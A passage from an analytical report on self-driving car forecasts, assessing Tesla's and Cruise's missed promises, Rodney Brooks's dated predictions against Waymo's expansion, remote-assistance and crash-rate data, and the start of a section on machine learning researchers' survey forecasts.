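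Brooks does not say how he chose the 20 statements. He was already a sceptic in 2017 and uses the chart to illustrate hype, so he may well have picked the boldest ones. Executives who expected no driverless cars before 2035 also had little reason to say so. But Brooks made the chart before the promises fell due, so he cannot have chosen them because they failed. A wider sample from the same year would still have included Honda, and so would have looked less uniform.

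The claim that none of the promises on the chart has been met, even late, also depends on Brooks's strict definition of "driverless". If cars that get remote help count, some of the promised services did arrive late, though from other companies. The definition matters most for the three promises due in 2025, when Waymo was already selling rides without a driver in five cities. In 2016, Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan expected "probably 2025 for the driverless car". That was about right for taxi services in a few places, but customers still could not buy a driverless car from Renault-Nissan.

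### Cruise

General Motors expected Cruise, a San Francisco company it owned, to launch a driverless car service in 2019. That year, Cruise postponed the launch to do more testing and gave no new date. It started carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco in 2022 and began charging them later that year.

Brooks took three rides with Cruise one evening in May 2022. The service ran from about 10:30 p.m. to 5 a.m. in good weather and avoided the most crowded parts of the city. The cars tended to make three right turns rather than turn left across oncoming traffic, and a journey took about twice as long as with a human driver. He congratulated Cruise on getting further than any other company, but said it had only about 32 cars and was losing $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year.

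In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A Cruise car then ran into the same pedestrian and dragged them tens of feet. Brooks writes that the company was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems, including this accident. State and federal investigations followed, and California suspended Cruise's permit. GM halted operations, and Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024). In December 2024 GM disbanded the service.

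The collision explains why Cruise stopped in 2023, but it may not explain why GM never restarted. GM had already spent billions of dollars on a service that was far from making a profit. Ford and Volkswagen had reached the same point in 2022, when they closed Argo, their joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion. They closed it because Ford no longer thought keeping 2,000 people on the problem was the best way to serve its customers.

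Cruise is also hard to score because forecasts about technology seldom state whether the predicted event has to last. Someone who predicted that GM would offer a paid driverless service by 2022 would have been right that year but would look wrong now.

### Tesla's promises from 2015 to 2025

Tesla kept giving dates after most of the industry had stopped. In December 2015 Elon Musk, its chief executive, told *Fortune* that the company would have complete autonomy in about two years, though Quartz's timeline lists the company's 2015 promise as three years. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from New York to Los Angeles by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, each able to earn its owner up to $30,000 a year.

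The million was to come largely from cars that customers had bought for their own use. Visconti points out in *The perpetual promise* that Tesla had long promised that every car it sold had the hardware for autonomy. If that had been true, one software update could have turned the whole fleet into taxis within days, making it possible to go from none to a million in a year. At the start of 2023, Brooks put the actual number at zero. The hardware claim also failed. According to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026), Tesla has told owners of cars with an older computer, called HW3, that it cannot support unsupervised driving.

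In a May 2025 interview, Musk again said he expected huge numbers of driverless Teslas, with "hundreds of thousands, if not over a million" on American roads by the end of 2026, in which passengers could sleep until they arrived (reported in NewsX's *Elon Musk Vows Hundreds of Thousands of Self-Driving Teslas by 2026*, 2025). A month later Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to intervene if necessary.

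On an earnings call that July, Musk said that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year. He had earlier described Tesla's technology as a general solution that works anywhere, unlike Waymo's, which expands city by city. If that were right, Tesla would need little more than cars to enter a new city, and it would be reasonable to expect very fast growth.

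Musk's promises shrank during 2025. In October he spoke of having 500 or more cars in the Austin area by the end of December. In November he spoke of doubling a fleet that had started with about 30. He had also wanted to expand to Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston that year, but Brooks wrote on 1 January 2026 that the service was not running in any of them. Tesla sold rides in the San Francisco Bay Area through the same app, but with a human driver in every car.

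A smaller promise from December 2025 came much closer to being met on time. Musk said that within about three weeks Tesla would have robotaxis in Austin carrying only passengers, and the first ones appeared in January. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* (2026) cites a tracking website's count of at most eight such cars by March, only four of them active in the previous 30 days. One enthusiast reported taking 58 robotaxi rides before he got one without a monitor on board.

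### Tesla's fleet in 2026

Texas law requires operators to disclose how many driverless vehicles they have, and the state's public register opened in late May 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 vehicles on it. In June, Tesla's entire robotaxi fleet was 59 cars in three Texas cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk's self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026). Garrett Nelson, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, said this fell well short of even his firm's "very bearish outlook".

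Passengers could not rely on those 59 cars either. A reporter who tested the service in Austin waited up to 30 minutes and at times could not book at all. Three rides out of ten had a safety monitor in the front seat. One car arrived but would not start, and the remote assistant advised hailing another.

In July Tesla said that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis, 380,000 of them (about 15 percent) without a monitor in the car (BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026)). By the end of September the company reported nearly 2 million unsupervised miles. The two figures may not cover the same kind of miles, since only the July figure is explicitly for paying customers, but unsupervised mileage clearly grew rapidly.

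The fleet grew even faster in the autumn. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026) counted 739 Teslas on the Texas register on 9 October and 1,556 on 25 November. Of the 1,556, 822 were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals, which had joined the Austin service in September. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that Tesla added 285 more Cybercabs the next day, bringing their number to 1,107. If the number of Model Ys had not changed, the fleet then totalled 1,841.

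These figures come from enthusiast and small technology sites, but anyone can check them against the public register. However, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), a registered car may not be carrying passengers, and the register does not record which city it serves. Hale reports that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. Some of the rest may have been in service unnoticed, while others were probably waiting for a launch in Dallas.

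Even the full count falls far short of the May 2025 forecast of "hundreds of thousands" of cars. That means at least 200,000, more than 100 times the number registered in Texas with five weeks of 2026 left. Tesla also had cars in Florida, but no plausible number there would close the gap. Tesla came closer to meeting the promise of 500 cars in Austin, passing that figure for Texas as a whole by early October, about nine months late.

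In January 2026 Brooks, a sceptic, said Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he would not be surprised if it never happened. Eight months later Tesla was offering public rides in such cars. His forecast was too pessimistic, unless "realistic" requires a larger service or one without remote help.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he would be "shocked" if the company's software did not work everywhere in the world in 2027, though people's access to it would depend on regulators (Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk* (2026)). The same report describes Tesla's current service as limited and available in only a handful of American cities, and Waymo as the clear leader. Musk became more cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab (Ehsan (2026), *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised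 Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Tesla would sell a few that month and more in 2027. Its staff were still moving stuck cars remotely, and the software to let owners do so was unfinished (Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026)).

### How the promised date moved

The table sets out how much time Musk allowed for each of these promises and what had happened when the time ran out.

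| Statement | Promise | Due | Time allowed | Position when due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | End of 2017 | 24 months | Missed |
| October 2016 | Hands-free drive across the United States | End of 2017 | 14 months | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | 20 months | None |
| May 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of autonomous Teslas in the US | End of 2026 | 19 months | About 1,800 registered in Texas in late November |
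| July 2025 | Rides for half the US population | End of 2025 | 5 months | Austin only, with monitors |
| October 2025 | 500 or more cars in the Austin area | End of 2025 | 2 months | Missed; 37 cars in March 2026 |
| December 2025 | Cars in Austin with no monitor | End of 2025 | 3 weeks | A few, in January 2026 |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised software that works worldwide | End of 2027 | 13 months | Not yet due |

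Between December 2015 and December 2026, the date for general autonomy slipped ten years, from the end of 2017 to the end of 2027, or about 11 months for each year that passed. If the starting point is the three-year promise of 2015, the date slipped nine years, or about ten months a year.

These calculations compare promises that are worded differently. The two forecasts of about a million cars are more alike. Musk made them six years and one month apart, and the target date moved by six years, from the end of 2020 to the end of 2026. Each time the goal was about 20 months away. A forecast that always puts an event the same distance in the future contains almost no information about when it will happen.

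Lyft handled its miss differently. Three years after Zimmer predicted that most of its rides would be autonomous by 2021, the company's filing for its stock market listing moved the date to 2029, because Lyft had concluded that the problem was harder than it thought. Missing a date is weak evidence of dishonesty or poor skill if the forecaster takes the miss into account next time.

Musk's latest promise is also narrower than the earlier ones because it concerns what the software can do, not how widely it is deployed. Outsiders could have counted rides to check his promise to serve half the population, but he named no test for software that works everywhere. If no European city has a Tesla robotaxi at the end of 2027, he can still say that the software was ready and blame the regulators. His stated confidence could be scored if someone supplied a test. A 99 percent forecast gets a Brier score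 of 0.0001 if the event happens and 0.98, nearly the worst possible, if it does not.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had given a more modest forecast in October. He expected customers' cars to drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, and only as part of Tesla's taxi network, in areas where its robotaxis already ran. In late 2026 the robotaxis ran in parts of six metropolitan regions, mostly on slower roads, and those in the Bay Area still had human drivers.

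### The companies' reasons for delay

Ford blamed its own forecast, and Cruise said in 2019 that it needed more testing. Tesla has mostly cited caution about safety and slow regulators.

In April 2026 Musk said that "convenience issues" were limiting the service. Tesla had programmed the cars for maximum safety, so they became "paranoid" and got stuck. Some hesitated to cross railway lines, could not handle broken traffic lights, or kept driving in loops around construction work. Nelson thought the caution was sensible, since one serious accident had led to the end of Cruise. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving at the University of South Carolina, saw it as a sign that the technology was not ready.

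The two views are compatible. A company can make an unreliable car safer by having it stop in uncertain situations, but then passengers wait and traffic backs up. Tesla accepted more stops to avoid more crashes, a tradeoff it would not have faced with a more reliable car. Tesla had also reported 17 incidents to the federal safety regulator in the first year, including two in which remote employees crashed a car at low speed.

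Musk has also blamed state and federal regulators, but they were probably not the main cause, because Tesla grew slowly even where there were few rules. In Texas, which had few, Tesla had 59 cars after a year. It obtained test permits in Arizona and Nevada in 2025 but had opened in neither state by June 2026. In California it had not taken the steps that would let it offer driverless rides. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told investors in July 2026 that "regulatory situations are different city by city". They also differed a year earlier, when Musk promised to reach half the country in five months.

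Regulation may become a bigger obstacle as the fleet grows. American rules generally require a brake pedal, which the Cybercab lacks. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 such vehicles, but Tesla did not apply. It instead certified the car itself as meeting the standards, which the federal regulator disputes. Tesla already had 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas by late November, so it would soon have reached the exemption's limit.

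### Money and the choice of dates

A company can benefit greatly from announcing an early date, even if the date turns out to be wrong. Tesla is the clearest case, since its share price depends on a business that hardly exists yet. In July 2026 its shares traded at more than 166 times expected annual earnings, far above other carmakers. The investment firm ARK attributes about 80 percent of the value it expects Tesla to have in 2031 to robotaxis, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys* (2026). Musk would have a lot to lose by telling investors to wait another ten years.

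Tesla's shares fell by 9.8 percent, losing more than $140 billion in value, the day after its executives took a more guarded tone on their July 2026 call. The executives were also answering questions about a rollout that had disappointed investors, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to their tone. Optimistic forecasts did not always bring large gains. The shares rose by less than 1 percent on the day in May 2025 when Musk forecast hundreds of thousands of autonomous cars.

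Promises also help to sell cars. In 2019 Musk called it "financially insane" to buy anything other than a Tesla, saying the car would soon be able to earn money. By the end of 2022 Tesla was charging $15,000 for its Full Self-Driving software, which still needed the driver's constant attention. A customer who didn't expect autonomy until 2035 would have had little reason to buy the software in 2022.

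Early dates may have helped companies raise money, because the work was expensive. Argo had spent $3.6 billion by the time it closed, and Cruise was losing $5 million a day with about 32 cars on the road. Investors are more likely to fund such losses if they expect revenue within a few years. Early dates may also have helped companies compete for engineers, but this is a guess from the companies' circumstances and doesn't show that anyone chose a date to attract staff.

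Comparing what a company told different audiences gives better evidence. Zimmer gave his 2021 date in a blog post, while Lyft gave 2029 in a document for investors, where a misleading statement can bring a lawsuit. Tesla offered its Bay Area rides through its robotaxi app, but its senior regulatory counsel told California officials in November 2025 that the software there was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". Both companies were more careful where a false statement could be penalized, though three years of disappointing progress would have justified a later date from Lyft anyway.

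Incentives don't fully explain the errors, because people with no cars to sell made the same mistake. Analysts at Morgan Stanley expected complete autonomous capability as early as 2018 and full market penetration by 2026. *Business Insider* forecast 10 million driverless cars, and Frey and Osborne thought that truck driving would soon be automated. GM and Ford spent billions of their own money, which suggests that they believed in the technology even if they exaggerated how soon it would be ready.

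A shared misjudgement of the problem therefore better explains why so many of the dates fell around 2020, though executives also had a financial reason to announce the earliest dates they believed possible. It explains less about Tesla after 2019, when Ford and Lyft revised their forecasts on the same evidence. Tesla's valuation gave Musk a stronger reason than most to keep promising, but his temperament may matter as much. He has also missed deadlines he set at SpaceX when it had no public share price to protect.

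## A sceptic's dated forecasts and the growth of Waymo, 2018 to 2026

Rodney Brooks, who built robots for homes and factories, had no driverless car to sell when he published his dated forecasts on 1 January 2018. He wanted to slow down expectations he thought were irrational, and he promised to review his forecasts every New Year's Day until 2050. By late 2026, most of his dates for driverless taxis had held. The exception was a taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in its service area, which Waymo offered in San Francisco about eight years before his earliest date. Brooks says this service doesn't count because people help the cars remotely.

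### How Brooks set and scored his dates

Brooks gave "no earlier than" and "by" dates, and marked some events "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) explains the colours he used to score the forecasts. Green means he was right, red that he was too pessimistic and blue that he was too optimistic. A "no earlier than" entry that has turned green can never turn red, however late the event comes. Brooks saw that this was generous, and said he might later give a paler blue to entries whose event still had not happened years after they turned green.

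In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), Brooks did not accept Covid as an excuse for optimists' missed dates. He argued that forecasts turn out too optimistic because forecasters underestimate how much delay unexpected events will cause, and that Covid was one such event.

He based his dates on a rule of thumb about how far a technology had progressed. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, it was a very long way off. If only prototypes existed, it was still a long way off. If people already used versions of it at scale, further progress might come fairly soon, provided anyone wanted it. Driverless cars had long been at the prototype stage. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour, while the people on board kept their hands off the controls.

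Brooks also thought that people adopt even finished technology slowly. His example was IPv6, a system of internet addresses that engineers defined in 1996 because the old system was running out of addresses. At the end of 2017 it carried between about 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on the category. He admitted that his own rule of thumb would have predicted universal use by about 2010.

He expected cities to adapt to driverless cars by setting aside lanes for them and marking pick-up points like bus stops. Early services would run only in certain areas, at certain hours and in certain weather, and hired drivers might drive the same cars the rest of the time.

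### Four entries scored

The table scores four of his entries twice, once counting services whose cars get remote help and once excluding them.

| Event | No earlier than | Remote help allowed | Remote help excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2022, later listed as 2021 | Correct: Cruise, San Francisco, 2022 | Correct so far |
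| A wider service in 10 major cities, in cars that have drivers at other times | 2025 | Correct: Waymo had 10 cities by March 2026 | Correct so far |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Open, probably correct | Open, very probably correct |
| Arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in a major city, even in a restricted area | 2032 | Too pessimistic by 8 years | Open |

The original table and the 2020 and 2021 reviews give 2022 for the first entry, but both lists that Brooks published in 2026 give 2021. This is probably a copying error, because Brooks says he has never changed that column. It does not affect the score, because Cruise first carried passengers without a driver in 2022. Cruise's service, with its limits on hours and weather, was also close to what he had described, apart from the marked stops.

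A critic could point to an earlier service, the driverless taxis that Waymo opened to the public in October 2020 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks argued that the service was not driverless, because remote staff still oversaw the cars and Waymo would not say that one person oversaw more than one car. He had also pointed out a year earlier that Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country. Both objections were reasonable, since a taxi with its own full-time remote overseer saves no labour and few people would call Chandler a major city.

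His date for ten cities was right, because Waymo did not reach that number before it. The company was in five cities at the end of 2025 and ten by March 2026. But he was wrong about the kind of service. He had imagined cars that switched between having a driver and not having one, partly because Tesla was promising that customers' own cars would work as taxis. He now thinks such a service is unlikely before 2050 and says he fell for the hype.

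In July 2026 Brooks declared the 50-city forecast correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to finish the year with ten cities, so it would have to add 40 in 2027 to reach 50. But by the end of October Waymo had 15 cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo tripled its cities in 2026, and if it tripled them again in 2027 it would have 45. The count also depends on whether cities within larger service areas count separately, as Chandler and San José are both among the country's 100 biggest cities but belong to such areas. Brooks will probably be right, though by a smaller margin than he expected.

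The last entry is the clearest error in the table if remote help is allowed. At the start of 2024, Brooks wrote that such a service had looked close until Cruise's problems came out. A year later he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

Brooks judged the pace of expansion well but badly overestimated how long the cars would take to cope with ordinary streets. He allowed at least three years between the first restricted service and service in ten cities, and it took about four, from 2022 to 2026. He allowed at least ten years between a restricted service and one that could go anywhere in its area, but that took about two. He may have overestimated this because he expected cities to make room for driverless cars. If the cars had needed special lanes and stops, pick-up and drop-off anywhere in the area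 would have been far away.

### Whether remote help disqualifies the cars

In November 2025 a delivery truck stood outside Brooks's house on a steep, narrow San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out over its tail lift. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car to make it back up, but it tried twice more. Eventually it turned partway round, paused, and drove off up the hill. He inferred that the car had called for help and that a person had told it where to go. He thought a human driver would have seen at once that the truck was not going to move.

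Brooks objected to remote help before Waymo beat his date. On 1 January 2019 he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". In 2021 he told reporters to ask whether a remote person could set a way-point to free a stuck car. In 2024, after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time, he said one must assume the same of Waymo unless it clearly denied it. By then he was also excluding cars that drove themselves but occasionally received instructions, which the 2019 comment does not clearly cover.

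How often the cars get help therefore matters a great deal. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the companies did not advertise the rate but that "it is believed to be every few miles of driving". Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission for the third quarter of 2026 suggests a much lower rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in 33.3 million miles, or one every 206 miles. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the quarter, about 25 for every stop.

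The count may leave out a good deal of human help. It covers stops, so it may exclude questions that a person answers while the car is still moving. It is unclear whether it includes the confirmation checks that overwhelmed Waymo's staff during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It probably excludes gig workers who close doors and customer agents who talk to passengers, since they do different work. But the filing would have to miss about 98 percent of interventions for the true rate to be one every four miles.

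The filing also allows a rough estimate of the labour involved. Its figures work out at about 1,760 stops a day, for a California fleet of more than 2,000 cars. If each stop occupied somebody for five minutes, which is a guess, about six people would be busy at an average moment. Waymo needs many more than that on duty because requests arrive in bursts, but even ten times as many would be far fewer than the one overseer per car that Brooks suspected in 2021.

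Two parts of Brooks's argument still hold despite these figures. The cars still need human help, and because the rate of stops was the same in the second and third quarters, that need grew in line with the miles driven. Relying on a control room also makes a taxi service fragile in ways that a taxi with a driver is not. An earthquake that took down the mobile network could cut thousands of cars off from help when they needed it most. Brooks says that remote help falls short of Level 4, but the SAE taxonomy allows it at that level, provided the remote person gives information or advice and does not drive.

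On balance, the 2032 entry was too pessimistic. In 2018 Brooks described it as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do, and a passenger in San Francisco could buy nearly the same thing from Waymo in 2024. His second objection, that the cars choose where to stop, fits his original wording better than his first. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he describes a ride in 2026 that left him somewhere other than his house, even after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. If "arbitrary" means the exact door, Waymo had not fully met the test, though stopping nearby is much closer to it than to the marked stops of his first entry.

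### Whether Waymo is a viable business

Brooks has another defence, which he published with the forecasts but has seldom used in scoring them. He wrote in the 2018 post that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and that the true test was whether the owners of driverless taxis were making money.

Waymo had probably not passed that test by late 2026. Alphabet reports Waymo's results within a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, Hong writes. A year earlier the quarterly loss was $1.43 billion. The division contains other businesses, so nobody outside Alphabet knows how much of the loss is Waymo's.

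Investors still regard the business as viable. They invested $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October Waymo closed its first loan, for $5 billion. Brooks's own comparison also weakens the profit test. He named Uber and Lyft as services that already did in 2018 what the last entry describes, and in 2021 he noted that the ride-share companies were still losing money. If a loss did not disqualify them, it is hard to see why it should disqualify Waymo.

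A profit test would also make "no earlier than" dates very easy to meet. Until a company showed a profit, all four entries would stay green or open, however many people rode in the cars. Brooks may be right that profits are far off, but he made that forecast separately in 2023, when he thought self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability", as quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*.

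### Waymo's own forecasts

Waymo was far too optimistic in 2018, the year Brooks published his table. In March it announced a deal with Jaguar Land Rover for up to 20,000 electric cars in the first two years of production, which was to start in 2020, and said the fleet could serve a million trips a day. In May it announced a deal with Fiat Chrysler for up to 62,000 minivans. Both figures were upper limits, so the plans are hard to call false, but investors and reporters could only take them as a sign of the scale Waymo expected.

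At the end of 2020, according to Brooks, Waymo was aiming for 100 rides a week. In May 2025 it had 1,500 Jaguars and was building its last 2,000, which would bring the total to about 3,500. Its whole fleet in 2026 was less than a fifth of the 20,000 cars planned for about 2022.

Waymo also overestimated how many trips each car would make. Its 2018 plan for a million trips a day from 20,000 cars implied 50 trips per car. In September 2026, its cars in California gave about 51,000 rides a day. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's list of Waymo's fleets, which has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. That is about 24 rides per car per day, about half the 2018 figure.

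Waymo's short-range forecasts have been more accurate. It promised two new cities for 2025 and added them. It then named five more for 2026 (Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando) and was carrying riders in all of them by March. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, it announced a more ambitious plan to use its new funding to help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year. By the end of October it was well behind schedule, having added about nine metropolitan areas.

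### From 50,000 rides a week to 500,000

At the start of 2024 robotaxis looked like a failure to many people. The authorities had ordered Cruise's cars off the streets, and a column in the Los Angeles Times said sceptics had been "ultimately validated". Waymo, which the order did not cover, kept operating. It was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024, and in March 2026 it announced 500,000 (reported in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*).

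If growth was steady, the time it took to double is the number of months divided by the number of doublings:

doubling time = 22 / log₂(500,000 / 50,000) = 22 / 3.32 ≈ 6.6 months

At that rate, Waymo would have given about 940,000 rides a week in September 2026 and 1.3 million a week in December. The table compares the trend with the other figures.

| Period | Trend, rides per week | Actual or estimated |
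|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2025, average | 220,000 | 288,000 |
| February 2026 | 450,000 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| September 2026 | 940,000 | About 650,000 (estimate) |

The 2025 average comes from Waymo's total of 15 million rides for the year. It is well above the trend, so rides grew faster than the trend at first and more slowly later. If the average is taken as the rate in mid-2025, rides doubled about every 11 months from then until March 2026. Anyone who extrapolated in March using a doubling time of 6.6 months was therefore assuming faster growth than Waymo was still achieving, because that figure is based only on the two ends of the period and misses the slowdown between them.

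Waymo did not publish a national figure for September, so the last row is an estimate. The California filing shows about 357,000 rides a week in the state. Herger puts the national fleet at 3,800 cars or more, with about 2,100 in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the national total was roughly 650,000 rides a week. It was probably lower, since Waymo had only just opened in several of the other cities. For the total to reach the trend, each car outside California would have needed to give about 50 rides a day, twice the Californian rate.

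Herger suggests a much higher total of around 4 million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week, which would be almost exactly on the trend, but his method counts the Los Angeles rides twice. He assigns 1.4 million monthly rides to the Bay Area and scales up by its share of the fleet. The filing's average of 1.36 million a month covers all of California, so his Bay Area figure already includes the Los Angeles rides, and scaling up to the national fleet adds them again.

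Waymo's growth is still remarkable for a service that Brooks thought was at least eight years away, but Waymo is small compared with the business it wants to replace. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, according to Liberal.gr, which is about 900 times as many as Waymo.

### The slowdown in 2026

Brooks writes that Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents. It began gradually restoring freeway access at the end of July. In California, which has the best data, rides fell in May and June from an April peak of about 330,000 a week. They averaged 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose by 24 percent in September.

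The freeway pause can explain at most part of the slowdown. Its timing fits the dip and the recovery, and a taxi that has to avoid freeways is slow over long distances, which gives passengers good reason to choose another one. But Hubbard had found growth in California already slowing in the first quarter, before the pause, and in September, with freeways open again, rides were only 8 percent above the April peak. They were 50 percent higher than a year earlier, a rate at which rides double about every 20 months.

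A shortage of cars is an unlikely cause. Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet that had grown faster than demand, cars moving into position for new areas, and poor distribution of cars while freeways were reopening. If any of these is right, more cars alone would not have added many rides that summer.

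The NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board also investigated how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software over the problem. The recall probably had little direct effect on rides, because Waymo can update its software without taking cars out of service for long. But an unresolved safety problem can still slow a company's expansion, and the freeway pause shows that Waymo was willing to give up rides to be cautious.

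California is Waymo's largest market and one of its oldest, so it may be closer to saturation than the rest of the country. Ridership in new cities starts from zero and can grow quickly for a while. The state's figures therefore probably exaggerate the national slowdown. Some measures of expansion are also poor guides to use. After the state approved a larger service area in August, the number of census tracts in Waymo's filing rose from 1,796 to 6,298 in a quarter when its rides fell.

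### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The strongest peer-reviewed safety comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used federally required reports to count the crashes of Waymo cars with no one behind the wheel, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They then compared the rates per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas.

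Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, fewer that set off an airbag, and fewer that caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

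The researchers work for a company with an obvious interest in the result, and Waymo supplied the mileage. But the crash reports are public, and a modest error in the mileage could not explain such large differences. The data end before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so they cannot show how safe its cars are on freeways, which it withdrew from in May 2026. They also cover the whole service, including any remote help, so they do not show what the software could do alone. Deaths are too rare to compare at this mileage.

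More recent figures are consistent with this but are harder to compare with human driving, because California counts any contact, however minor, and human drivers do not report every scraped bumper. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published such data. Part of the fall could also come from where and when the cars drove. Miles driven without passengers do not alone explain it, since collisions per ride also fell, by 29 percent.

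## AI researchers' survey dates for truck driving, essays and novels

Most forecasts of driverless cars came from people who made no forecasts about creative work. Frey and Osborne covered both, and a series of surveys that began in 2016 collected forecasts in both fields from hundreds of machine learning researchers. In the first survey, the researchers gave even odds that a machine could write a good school history essay by 2026, do a truck driver's job by 2027 and write a best-selling novel by 2049. Machines could write such essays about three years early, but in late 2026 nearly all heavy trucks still had drivers.

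### Who answered in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 (21 percent) responded. Most worked at universities and about a fifth in industry, so few had a commercial interest in promoting driverless vehicles.

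People with strong views may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the team compared respondents with about 400 people who did not reply. Respondents had fewer citations on average (roughly 2,700 against 4,500) and had started their doctorates more recently (8.6 years before the survey against 11.1). Neither citations nor seniority predicted the date a respondent gave for human-level AI, so these differences probably did little to distort that result. The team did not report the same check for the truck or essay dates.

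A bigger worry is that few machine learning researchers build vehicles or write novels, although they know how fast their own methods are improving. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and a third of respondents said they had thought only a little or very little about when human-level AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues point to a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which roboticists and other AI experts gave similar dates for human-level AI, 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for the others. That agreement is reassuring about the forecasts for human-level AI, but roboticists might still have been more careful about trucks.

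Each person also saw only some of the 32 milestones. The 2016 date for essays rests on 42 answers, the one for songs on 38 and the one for best-sellers on 27. The 2023 survey had about 250 answers per milestone, so a modest change from a 2016 date may only reflect how few people answered in 2016.

### How three numbers from each person became one date

Respondents gave three estimates for each milestone to show their uncertainty. Some gave the number of years until the chance of reaching it would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. Others gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, such as 10 years.

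Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 1, and two numbers, the shape and the scale, control how it bends and how far it stretches. They then averaged everyone's curves:

combined probability by year t = (1/n) × Σ (probability that person i gives by year t)

The survey's date for a milestone is the year in which the combined probability reaches 50 percent, which may differ from the middle respondent's date. For example, if three people think the chance that a milestone is still out of reach halves every 5, 10 and 60 years respectively, their own 50 percent dates are 5, 10 and 60 years away. The combined probability reaches 50 percent after about 12 years, close to the middle person's 10, but it reaches 80 percent only after about 49 years, compared with the middle person's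 23. The gap widens because the later part of the combined curve depends mostly on the slowest forecaster.

The method also assumes that no machine has reached the milestone yet and that one eventually will. If a respondent thinks a machine can already do the task, the curve cannot show that belief.

### What counted as success

The truck question concerned an occupation, and the other three concerned tasks:

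- For the truck driver, it had to be possible to build machines that did the job "better and more cheaply than human workers".
- For the essay, a machine had to answer a question from a high-school history class, such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution. The result had to be one that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors".
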